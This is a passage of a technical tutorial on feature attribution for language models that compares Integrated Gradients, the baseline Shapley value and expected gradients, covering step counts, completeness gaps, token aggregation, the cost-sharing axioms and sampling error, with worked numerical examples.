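Keeping the mask and positions fixed can also change what the reference means. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier's uncertainty about medical questions, measured from 0 to 1. In one invented case, adding a test result to the prompt lowered the uncertainty by 0.479. To use the prompt without the test result as the reference, they aligned the matching text, filled the remaining positions with padding, and kept the longer prompt's mask and positions. The uncertainty for the full prompt was 0.0026 higher than for this padded reference. The IG scores added up to almost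 exactly 0.0026, so the completeness gap was tiny, but they did not explain the drop of 0.479. Running the model normally on the reference text and comparing the output with f(x′) exposes the problem before any attribution.

### How many steps to use

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores to within 5 percent of the output difference. For a translation model they used 100 to 1,000 steps, because the network was "highly nonlinear". Wang and Atanasova measured the gap between the sum and the output difference with 100 to 1,500 steps on four open-weight language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap changed little beyond about 500 steps. For Qwen, it shrank more slowly and varied more, so they used 1,000 steps for that model.

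Other recent work uses far fewer steps. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, typically use 32 to trace how tokens influence one another within the layers of BERT, an older language model. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, use 8 to explain the next-token logit of models that process both images and text. They compute the scores with Captum, another attribution library, and state that the scores satisfy completeness. The exact integral does satisfy it, but an 8-step approximation may not come close, and they don't report the gap.

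*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses IG with only 5 integration steps to measure how strongly the steps of a model's written reasoning influence one another. IG gave about the same results as the plain gradient but took much more computation. The similarity may come partly from approximating the integral with so few steps, so it is weak evidence that accurate IG would add nothing.

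At the other extreme, Achara and colleagues used 512 steps for most references in one calculation and 2,048 for the five most difficult, all in 32-bit arithmetic. In a related calculation on Llama, one 16-bit number format had produced infinite or undefined values, which adding steps cannot fix, while another had not.

No single number of steps therefore suits every model. The gap is a better guide, but its size should usually be judged against the difference between the logits f(x) and f(x′). A gap of 0.1 is small if that difference is 10, but not if it is 0.2. When the logits are nearly equal, even a negligible gap is a large percentage of the difference, so it makes more sense to compare the gap with the sizes of the individual scores.

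### Errors that the completeness gap misses

The gap measures only the error in the total of the scores, and errors in individual scores can cancel in that total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the error in the numerical integral of g′, the combined rate of change from all the features.

For example, let

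f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1),

with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2). The first input raises the output by 1 in the first half of the path, and the second raises it by 1 in the second half. The correct scores are 1 and 1. The right-endpoint sum gives the following values:

| Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 |
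| 25 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 2 | 0 |

The gap is zero in every row because the output rises at a constant rate along the path, even though only one of the two inputs raises it at any given point. Someone who checked only the gap would stop after one step and conclude that x₁ had no effect.

Something similar can happen in real networks. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output of an image classifier among its internal pathways. With 8 steps, the fewest tested, the contributions summed to within 1 percent of the output difference. The largest individual contributions needed more steps to settle. With 64 steps, their overlap with the results from 512 steps exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

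A second check is to double the number of steps and compare the scores. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains predictions from Earth-system models, correlates the scores at m and 2m steps and also reports the gap as a percentage. The gap would reveal if all the scores were too small by the same factor, whereas the correlation would stay at 1. Comparing only the order of the tokens is a weaker check still. When Achara and colleagues drew more samples for expected gradients, the averaged version of IG, the new token rankings had a median correlation of 0.995 with the earlier ones. Yet the sum of the scores typically missed the output difference by 0.065, well above their tolerance of 0.01.

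Some methods remove the gap by design. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a prediction among the layers of a language model, assigns each step the actual change in output instead of the change estimated from the gradient. These changes add up to the correct total with any number of steps. This is an improvement for whole layers, because each layer's score is the output after it minus the output before it. Dividing a step's change among tokens would still require gradients, which could give the wrong shares. In the example above, one step would still give scores of 0 and 2. Because the gap would always be zero, it could not reveal this error, and an analyst would have to compare scores from different numbers of steps.

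Even perfect integration says nothing about whether the reference was a sensible choice, since completeness holds for every reference.

### From embedding coordinates to token scores

In a language model, the features in the IG formula are the coordinates of the embeddings. DistilBERT has 768 coordinates per token, so a sentence of 10 tokens gets 7,680 scores. Adding up the scores of each token's coordinates gives

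IG(token t) = (eₜ − e′ₜ) · ḡₜ,

where eₜ and e′ₜ are the token's embedding and its reference embedding, ḡₜ is the average gradient along the path, and the dot is a dot product. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the score in this form, with the embedding of a mask token as the reference. The sum keeps the sign, so the reader can see whether a token raised or lowered the output. It also keeps completeness, because it only groups the terms of the total.

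The main alternative is the norm of the token's vector of coordinate scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Liu and colleagues use it in their comparison with IG. Suppose one token has coordinate scores of 3 and −2, and another has 1 and 1. Their sums are 1 and 2, which add up to the output difference of 3. Their norms are about 3.6 and 1.4, which add up to about 5 and rank the tokens in the opposite order. Norms are never negative, so they cannot show that a token lowered the output.

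The norm also depends on the choice of axes for the embedding space, even though that choice doesn't affect what the model computes. Suppose a token's embedding differs from its reference by (1, 1), and its average gradient is (1, −1). The coordinate scores are 1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their norm is about 1.4. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and have the next layer undo the rotation, every text still produces the same output, but the difference becomes (√2, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −√2). Both coordinate scores are now 0, and so is the norm. The sum is still 0 because it is a dot product, which doesn't change when the axes are rotated.

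This is a strong reason to use the sum by default. The norm can still help to find tokens whose coordinates have large effects in opposite directions, but it is not a share of the output. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by norm but check completeness with the signed sums.

Taking absolute values after adding up the coordinates avoids the dependence on axes, but still loses the sign and completeness. Wang and Atanasova take the absolute score of each input token for each answer token, then add these up over the answer and over the pieces of each word. If a word's two pieces score 2 and −1.5 for a single answer token, the word gets 3.5, although its signed scores add up to 0.5.

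Jiang and colleagues add up absolute scores to compare how much a model relies on the text and on the image. This method can favour whichever input has more tokens. A hundred image tokens with scores alternating between 0.1 and −0.1 would outweigh a single word with a score of 3, because their absolute scores total 10 even though their net effect is zero.

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, report two numbers for each segment of a model's reasoning. "Strength" is the sum of the absolute token scores divided by the square root of the number of tokens, and "consistency" is the absolute value of the sum of the scores divided by the sum of their absolute values. A segment with token scores of 2, −1 and 1 has a strength of 4/√3, or about 2.3, and a consistency of 2/4 = 0.5. Consistency is lower when positive and negative scores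 cancel more, which strength doesn't show because it ignores their signs. In the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that 30 to 40 percent of the segments accounted for 80 percent of the total strength.

### One presence variable per token

The summed score has another justification: it is exactly what IG gives if each token is a single feature. Give each token t a presence variable pₜ between 0 and 1, and set its embedding to

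e′ₜ + pₜ(eₜ − e′ₜ).

At pₜ = 0 the token has its reference embedding, and at pₜ = 1 its real one. Let F(p₁, …, pₙ) be the model's output as a function of these n variables. By the chain rule,

∂F/∂pₜ = (eₜ − e′ₜ) · ∇ₜf,

where ∇ₜf is the gradient with respect to the embedding of token t. Apply IG to F, from all zeros to all ones. Each variable moves a distance of 1, and at position α on the path all of them equal α, which gives the same embeddings as before. The score of token t is therefore the average of (eₜ − e′ₜ) · ∇ₜf along the original line, which is the sum of its coordinate scores.

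The same argument works for larger units. If the pieces of a word, or all the words of a sentence, share one presence variable, that variable's IG score is the sum of the token scores. An analyst can compute token scores once and add them to score any larger unit. Shapley values don't generally allow this. For F = p₁ · p₂ · p₃, both methods give each token ⅓. If the second and third tokens form one unit, IG gives that unit ⅔, but the Shapley value gives it ½ because there are now only two players.

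The function F also defines the coalition game for the baseline Shapley value, where v(S) is the value of F with pₜ set to 1 for the tokens in a subset S and to 0 for the others. The Shapley value uses F only at these corners of the unit cube, whereas IG uses the gradients of F along the diagonal, where pₜ is the same for every token.

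## When Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree

IG and the baseline Shapley value divide the same total, f(x) − f(x′), and both satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, but they can give different scores. The four axioms determine a single rule only for a coalition game, in which every player is either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when features can also take values in between. Economists had already met this problem when dividing the cost of a shared service, and both methods come from their work.

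### Two rules for sharing a cost

Suppose several towns draw water from one plant. Town i demands xᵢ units, and f(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. Under the Shapley–Shubik method, each town's full demand arrives in one step, and the town pays its Shapley value. Under the Aumann–Shapley method, all the demands grow together from zero to full size, and each town pays the current marginal cost for each extra unit it demands.

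With a reference of zero, the baseline Shapley value is the Shapley–Shubik method and IG is the Aumann–Shapley method. The features replace the towns, and the model's output replaces the cost. Shubik (1984) writes in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* that the suggestion of reinterpreting Shapley's axioms dates from 1962. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published their theory in a 1974 book on games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone.

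### Splitting each feature into small players

The first link between the two methods comes from splitting each feature into m small players, each of which moves the feature by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m, and letting all the players arrive in random order. With m = 1, this gives the ordinary baseline Shapley value.

When m is large and a fraction α of all the players has arrived, about the same fraction of each feature's players has arrived, so the input is close to x′ + α(x − x′), a point on IG's straight line. A player of feature i that arrives then changes the output by about (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Summing over the feature's m players gives xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the average gradient along the line, which is the IG score. The argument works if f is smooth.

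Take f = x₁²·x₂ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). With two players per feature there are six equally likely patterns of arrival, in which x₁ adds 0, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. The average is 7/12. For any m, the score of x₁ works out to 2/3 − 1/(6m):

| Players per feature | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
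| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| No limit (IG) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

### The same diagonal, a different function

The second link keeps whole tokens as players. Recall the function F(p₁, …, pₙ), the model's output when each token's embedding is a fraction pᵢ of the way from its reference to its real value. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced another function on the same cube:

M(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) · ∏ pᵢ (for i in S) · ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (for i not in S),

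where the sum runs over all subsets S. This is the average value of the game when each token i is present with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. F and M are equal at the corners of the cube, where every pᵢ is 0 or 1, but they can differ elsewhere. F(½, …, ½) is the output for a single input in which every embedding is halfway to its reference. M(½, …, ½) is the average output over all 2ⁿ inputs in which each token is either wholly present or wholly absent.

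To get the Shapley value from M, let each token arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders of arrival equally likely. If token i arrives at time q, each of the others is already there with probability q. The expected marginal contribution of token i is then the derivative of M with respect to pᵢ at the point (q, …, q), and averaging over arrival times gives

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂pᵢ (q, …, q) dq.

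The IG score of the same token is

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pᵢ (α, …, α) dα.

So the Shapley value is the score IG would give if the model were M instead of F. Chen and colleagues describe sampling methods based on the first formula. These methods draw a value of q, then draw a random subset that includes each of the other tokens with probability q.

For the "not very good" example, M = −n + 2g − 3ng + vg, where n, v and g are the presence variables of the three tokens. The derivative with respect to n is −1 − 3g, which averages −2.5 along the diagonal. This average equals the Shapley value of "not" found earlier.

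The two methods agree whenever F and M are the same function, which happens exactly when F is linear in each variable separately. A product of different features has this property, but the square of a feature does not. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) gives an example in which a total is the product of figures for two departments and a currency rate. The total rises from 4 · 1 · 1 = 4 to 5 · 12 · 1.5 = 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the end point gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, although the total rose by only 86. IG and the Shapley value both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

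They also agree in other cases, such as when the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, or when all the features are interchangeable. None of these conditions is guaranteed to hold in a language model. The softmax in its attention layers, its activation functions and its normalisation steps all make the output change nonlinearly as a token's embedding moves toward the reference.

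If F is a polynomial, replacing every power of a variable, such as p₁², with the variable itself turns F into M. The values at the corners stay the same because 0 and 1 are equal to their own powers. We can therefore compute the Shapley value by removing the exponents from F and applying IG to the result.

### Three functions that separate the methods

The reference is zero in each case:

| Function | Input | IG | Baseline Shapley value |
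|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁²·x₂ | (1, 1) | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

The minimum represents a model that needs two pieces of evidence and is limited by the weaker one. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller, so only x₁ has a non-zero gradient and Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because the output is zero when either feature is zero, so whichever is added second raises it by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced this example, thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

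Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function at (5, 1), but their own definition gives 0.5 each. The reported scores result from leaving an absent feature out of the minimum instead of setting it to zero. If x₁ arrives first, the minimum of 5 alone is 5, and x₂ then lowers it by 4. If x₂ arrives first, it adds 1, and x₁ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. The same mistake is possible with text, because deleting a token and replacing it with a reference token define different games.

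For x₁²·x₂, the gradient at position α is (2α², α²), which averages to (2/3, 1/3). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the general rule that IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features that occur in it. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it one half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive. Their criticism seems fair for a quantity that can vary continuously. But if x₁ is a token that is either present or absent, x₁¹⁰⁰ and x₁ are equal, and the exponent affects only the model's output for fractions of a token.

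In the third example, the gradient with respect to both features is 3(6α)², which averages 36 along the path. Multiplying by the feature values, 5 and 1, gives IG attributions of 180 and 36. For the Shapley value, x₁ adds 125 if it comes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it comes second, which averages 170 and leaves 46 for x₂. The smaller feature gets more than under IG because it comes after x₁ in half the orderings, when the cube is steep.

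### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that IG has a claim to be the right method when the methods disagree. One of their two basic axioms is implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to produce the same scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. They reason that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent one function in several ways, and that training could end at any of them. IG satisfies the axiom because gradients depend only on the function. DeepLIFT doesn't, because its scores can depend on how the layers are arranged.

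The baseline Shapley value satisfies it too, since it uses nothing but outputs, so the axiom gives no reason to prefer IG. For language models it may even favour the Shapley value. "Every input" includes blended embeddings that correspond to no text. Suppose one model's F is the M of the "not very good" example and another's is

F = M + 6n(1 − n)v.

The extra term is zero whenever n is 0 or 1, so the two models give identical outputs for all eight subsets of the phrase, and a user who can only type text cannot tell them apart. The Shapley values are −2.5, 0.5 and 1 for both models. IG gives the same values for the first model, but −3.5, 1.5 and 1 for the second.

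Kinks cause a smaller problem. For max(x₁, x₂) with an input of (1, 1) and a reference of zero, the two features are equal all along the line from the reference to the input, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it. A programmer can write the function as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. If the software sets the gradient of a ReLU at 0 to 0, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0 and 1 for the first version and 1 and 0 for the second. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) extends the Aumann–Shapley formula to functions with kinks by taking the derivative slightly off the line. Giving both sides of the line equal weight also yields ½ for each feature here.

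### Path methods

The next step in the 2017 argument concerns path methods, which follow some path γ(t) from the reference to the input and give feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

IG is the path method for the straight line from x′ to x. An order of arrival also defines a path, which changes one feature at a time along the edges of the box between x′ and x. The Shapley value is the average of the attributions over all n! such paths.

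*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates how much the scores depend on the path. For f = x₁·x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal gives each input ½, while a path that moves x₁ from 0 to 1 before moving x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

They also tighten the condition for completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which isn't quite enough. Cantor's staircase function climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so IG would give its only input a score of 0. Completeness holds if there is a limit to how fast the output can change and the gradient exists at almost every point of the path itself.

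Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They relied on a theorem in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) that represents additive cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases, so attribution scores must be allowed to be negative.

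Their counterexample again uses f = x₁·x₂, now with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path makes a detour:

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1). The output stays at 0.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1). The output rises by 1, and x₁ gets the credit.
3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0). The output falls by 1, and x₂ gets the blame.

The scores are 1 and −1. This method satisfies all the axioms on the 2017 list, but x₂ gets a score of −1 even though it has the same value in the input and the reference. A path that moves each feature in only one direction cannot produce these scores, and neither can an average of such paths. The 2017 axioms were evidently meant to allow only methods that use such paths, but they allow others too.

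Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its reference value toward its input value never lowers the output. With this addition, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of one-directional path methods, at least for smooth functions. The proof adds to f a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, so that Friedman's theorem applies. It then subtracts the linear function's scores, which the axioms fix. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the kinks. In 2022 they left open whether the original axioms alone would allow any method that isn't an average of path methods, even counting paths that double back.

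The new axiom is hard to object to. But the repaired theorem still admits the Shapley value, which is an average of one-directional paths.

### Symmetry and the choice of a single path

Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to choose the straight line among possible paths, claiming that IG is the only path method that satisfies it. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference.

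Lerma and Lucas found others. The condition applies only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value, so a method can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all the rest. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example, in which feature i is at

x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

at time t. For f = x₁·x₂ with a reference of zero and an input of (1, 1), this is the straight line. At (1, ½) it is a curve, and the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, whereas IG gives 0.25 each. Lerma and Lucas admit that such paths are artificial and see no reason to use them in place of straight lines.

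*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a less artificial case, adapts the path to the model to reduce noise. It proves that symmetric features get equal scores if their values are equal at every point on the path. However, because the path depends on the model, the scores for a sum of two models may not equal the sum of their separate scores.

The 2023 repair adds affine scale invariance, which requires that a feature's score not depend on its units, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. One can then rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so the path must have the same shape for every input, and symmetry makes that shape a straight line. For tokens, the presence variables already run from 0 to 1, so symmetry alone makes the path straight if the analyst applies one fixed path to them.

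The theorem still assumes a single path. If averages over paths are allowed, the Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for symmetry in 2017, but they set the Shapley value aside, mainly because it takes many model runs and requires unnatural mixtures of input and reference. These are reasons to compute IG, but they don't show that its division of the credit is the correct one.

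### Proportionality against demand monotonicity

Sundararajan and Najmi made a different argument in 2020, which compares the methods directly. They claim that linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance leave only IG if one adds the first of these axioms, and only the baseline Shapley value if one adds the second:

- Proportionality: if the reference is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, the scores are proportional to the feature values.
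- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature's value must not lower its score.

In the (x₁ + x₂)³ example, proportionality requires scores in the ratio 5 to 1. IG's scores of 180 and 36 have this ratio, but the Shapley value's scores of 170 and 46 don't.

The underlying results come from Friedman and Moulin (1995), *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*. They also proved that no additive cost-sharing method that satisfies dummy can combine scale invariance with both of these axioms.

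The 2020 proof has the same gap as the 2017 one. It assumes that any linear, scale-invariant attribution method acts like a cost-sharing method. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample, the method that gives a single feature the score f(x′) − f(x). It is linear and scale-invariant, but it would assign a negative share of a rising cost, which a cost-sharing method can't do. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap for IG by proving that it is the only method that satisfies linearity, affine scale invariance, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Their theorem doesn't assume a single path. The Shapley value satisfies all of these axioms except proportionality, so proportionality is the only one that rules it out.

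Two more of their theorems derive IG from other axioms. One replaces proportionality with symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if the output never rises faster with one feature than with another, the first feature's score per unit of movement must not be higher than the second's. In the (x₁ + x₂)³ example the two rates are equal everywhere, so the scores per unit must be equal. IG gives 36 per unit for both features, while the Shapley value gives 34 and 46. The other theorem takes the rule about exponents as an axiom and extends it to other smooth functions by approximation. It is correct, but it gives no reason to accept IG to anyone who doubts the rule.

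### Which axiom suits tokens

If a return depends only on the total invested, an obvious way to divide it is to pay investors in proportion to what they put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems less natural for explaining models.

Proportionality alone does little to constrain the scores of presence variables, because every token that is present has the value 1. But suppose each token adds evidence wᵢ to an internal total, and the output depends only on that total. Proportionality and affine scale invariance together then require the tokens' scores to be proportional to their weights wᵢ. This requirement can give odd results, even though it sounds reasonable.

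Suppose two tokens have weights 3 and 1, and the output is their weighted sum, capped at 1. Either token alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. IG gives the tokens scores of 0.75 and 0.25, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5. IG's scores reflect how much evidence each token supplies inside the model. But the two tokens have identical effects in any experiment that removes or restores tokens, so the difference between IG's scores doesn't help someone who wants to know how the text affects the output.

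Opposing evidence is a more serious problem. Suppose the weights are 5 and −5 and the output is the cube of the total. The output is 0 with both tokens present, −125 without the first, and 125 without the second. The two tokens cancel at every point on IG's path, so the total stays at 0, where the cube's gradient is 0. IG therefore gives both tokens a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives 125 and −125. A prompt with equally strong reasons for and against an answer could produce this pattern, and a reader of the IG scores would conclude that neither reason mattered.

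Demand monotonicity doesn't fit tokens exactly either, because a token has no quantity to increase. A natural equivalent is to replace a word with a stronger one, such as "good" with "excellent". If the model treats the stronger word as more of the same evidence, and more of that evidence never lowers the output, the word's attribution score shouldn't fall.

A small change in the input can change IG scores sharply. Take min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ = 3, and raise x₁ from 2.9 to 3.1. The output rises from 2.9 to 3, but the IG score of x₁ falls from 2.9 to 0, because x₂ is now the smaller feature and gets all the credit. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 1.45 to 1.5. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG scores can be this sensitive in networks with ReLU or max units, and that the sensitivity is bounded if the gradient changes at a bounded rate. Even then, the scores could differ a lot between nearby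 inputs, so comparing IG scores between two versions of a prompt is risky.

Sundararajan and Najmi mention that proportionality has one advantage, since it forces a smooth transition from the reference to the input. For images, the intermediate inputs are darker and lighter versions of the same picture, which look more natural than a patchwork of real and black pixels. The advantage largely disappears with text, because an input partway between a filler token and a real one is not a token at all, whereas a patchwork of real and filler tokens is strange but still a sequence of tokens.

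IG has the advantage that its token scores add up to word scores, but an analyst who uses Shapley values can largely make up for this by treating whole words as the players from the start. An analyst who uses IG has a harder problem, because two strong tokens that cancel can both get zero scores, and nothing in the scores shows that this has happened. For questions about how the words of a prompt affect the output, demand monotonicity is the more reasonable requirement, and the Shapley value is the better standard when there is enough compute to calculate it.

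## Expected gradients and GradientSHAP: averaging over references and noise

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a single reference, so the choice of reference affects the scores. For example, black pixels always score zero when the reference is an all-black image, even if the classifier recognises an object by its dark parts. Expected gradients averages the Integrated Gradients scores over many references, usually examples from the model's training data.

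In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients* (2021), Erion, Janizek and colleagues developed the method for use during training. They penalised a model for unwanted attributions, such as scores that differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. This requires new attributions at every training step, and full IG would have needed hundreds of extra gradients each time. They therefore wanted an estimate that needed little computation, even if it was noisy.

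### One method under several names

The SHAP software library computes expected gradients with GradientExplainer, and Captum does so with GradientShap. Papers that use either tool may call the method GradientSHAP, Gradient SHAP or SHAP-Gradient. The formula comes from Erion, Lundberg and colleagues. Captum instead cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper as the source, as does the *Gradient Shap* documentation for Interpreto, a library for explaining language models. That paper introduced KernelSHAP and several other approximations, but not expected gradients.

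### From two averages to one

Let D be a distribution of references. The expected-gradients score of feature i is its average IG score:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from D.

IG already contains an average, because integrating over α from 0 to 1 gives the mean over values of α drawn uniformly from that range. An average of averages can be written as a single average over random pairs of x′ and α:

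EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

IG multiplies the integral by the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In expected gradients, this factor has to be inside the average because it varies with the reference. For each reference, the IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the expected-gradients scores add up to f(x) − E[f(x′)], the output for x minus the average output over the references.

The single average leads to a simple sampling procedure:

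1. Draw a reference x′ at random from the reference set.
2. Draw α at random between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the point x′ + α(x − x′).
4. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at that point.
5. Multiply each coordinate of the gradient by the same coordinate of x − x′. For a language model, add up the products for each token.
6. Repeat N times and average the results.

Take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as equally likely references. If the procedure draws (0, 0) and α = 0.3, it evaluates the gradient at (0.3, 0.3). The gradient there is also (0.3, 0.3), and each feature scores 0.3. If it draws (1, 1), the reference equals the input and both features score 0. Over many draws each score averages 0.25. The two averages sum to 0.5, which equals the output at the input minus the average output at the references (1 − 0.5).

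With 200 draws, this takes 200 forward and backward passes. Running IG separately with 50 steps for each of 200 references would take 10,000.

For a fixed number of passes N, using more references is usually better than using more points per reference. Let B be the variance of a feature's IG score between references, and W the average variance of its contribution between random points on the same line. If every pass uses a new reference, the variance of the estimate is (B + W)/N. Using m evenly spaced points for each of N/m references removes most of the variance from W but leaves about mB/N. This is better only if W exceeds (m − 1)B, or 49B when m = 50, which can happen if all the references give nearly the same scores.

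With only one reference, B is zero and the procedure becomes a random approximation of IG, so there is no reason to use it. For the product above with a reference of (0, 0), a single gradient at the midpoint gives the exact scores of 0.5 each, while five random points give scores with a standard error of 0.13.

### Averaging references is not the same as using their average

Averaging the references first and running IG once can give a different result from running IG on each reference and averaging the attributions. For the same product, the references (0, 0) and (1, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5). Between that point and the input (1, 1), the average gradient is 0.75 for each feature and each feature moves by 0.5, so IG gives each feature 0.375.

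| Reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two sets of scores | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average reference (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The totals differ because the output at the average reference is 0.25, while the average of the two reference outputs is 0.5. The shortcut gives the right answer for a linear model, but isn't guaranteed to for a language model. The average of many embeddings is also not the embedding of any token, whereas expected gradients starts every line from a real text when the references are real texts.

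### How many draws to use

The standard error of an expected-gradients score falls in proportion to 1/√N. For the product with two references, a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.32, which gives these standard errors for a true score of 0.25:

| Draws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 (Captum's default) | 0.144 |
| 10 (Interpreto's default) | 0.102 |
| 200 (SHAP's default) | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 |

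Captum's default of five draws is far too low for this function. In about 3 percent of runs, all five draws would be the reference (1, 1), and both features would score exactly zero.

Erion and colleagues tested how many references they needed on a synthetic dataset with 60 features. They compared scores from smaller samples with those from all 1,000 examples, and found that the scores had largely settled by 100 to 200 references. During training, they found that one reference per example was enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. Explaining a single prediction doesn't involve this averaging, so the training result doesn't justify using only one reference there.

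According to the documentation for an older version of SHAP, 100 background examples are good, 1,000 are very good, and the amount of computation grows with the number supplied. In the code, however, each pass uses one example picked at random, so the amount of computation depends on the number of draws. With the default of 200 draws, supplying 1,000 examples takes no more passes than supplying 100, but it doesn't reduce the error from having only 200 draws.

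For every draw, Captum can return the completeness gap, which it calls the "convergence delta". A single delta is not very informative because it can be far from zero even when the code is correct. For example, with f = x₁·x₂, a reference of (0, 0) and an input where f(x) = 1, a draw at α gives scores that add up to 2α, so the gap ranges from −1 to 1. Only the average over many draws should be close to zero. Even that average won't show whether the sampled references happen to have unusually high outputs, because Captum computes each delta using the reference from that draw. A better check is to run the model on the whole reference set, subtract the average output from f(x), and compare the result with the sum of the scores.

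In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) apply these methods to bank forecasts. They recommend reporting standard errors as well as the completeness gap, and using a fixed random seed so that others can reproduce the result.

### SmoothGrad and the noise option

The tools can also add random noise to the input, an idea from a 2017 method called SmoothGrad. Its inventors argued that the gradient at a single point fluctuates too much to be meaningful, and that a local average is more informative. In the notation of DEEL, a research project on dependable AI, the SmoothGrad explanation is

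E[∇f(x + δ)] ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇f(x + δₖ),

where each coordinate of δ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad has no reference and doesn't satisfy completeness. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, class it as a local method, which measures how the output responds to small changes around the input.

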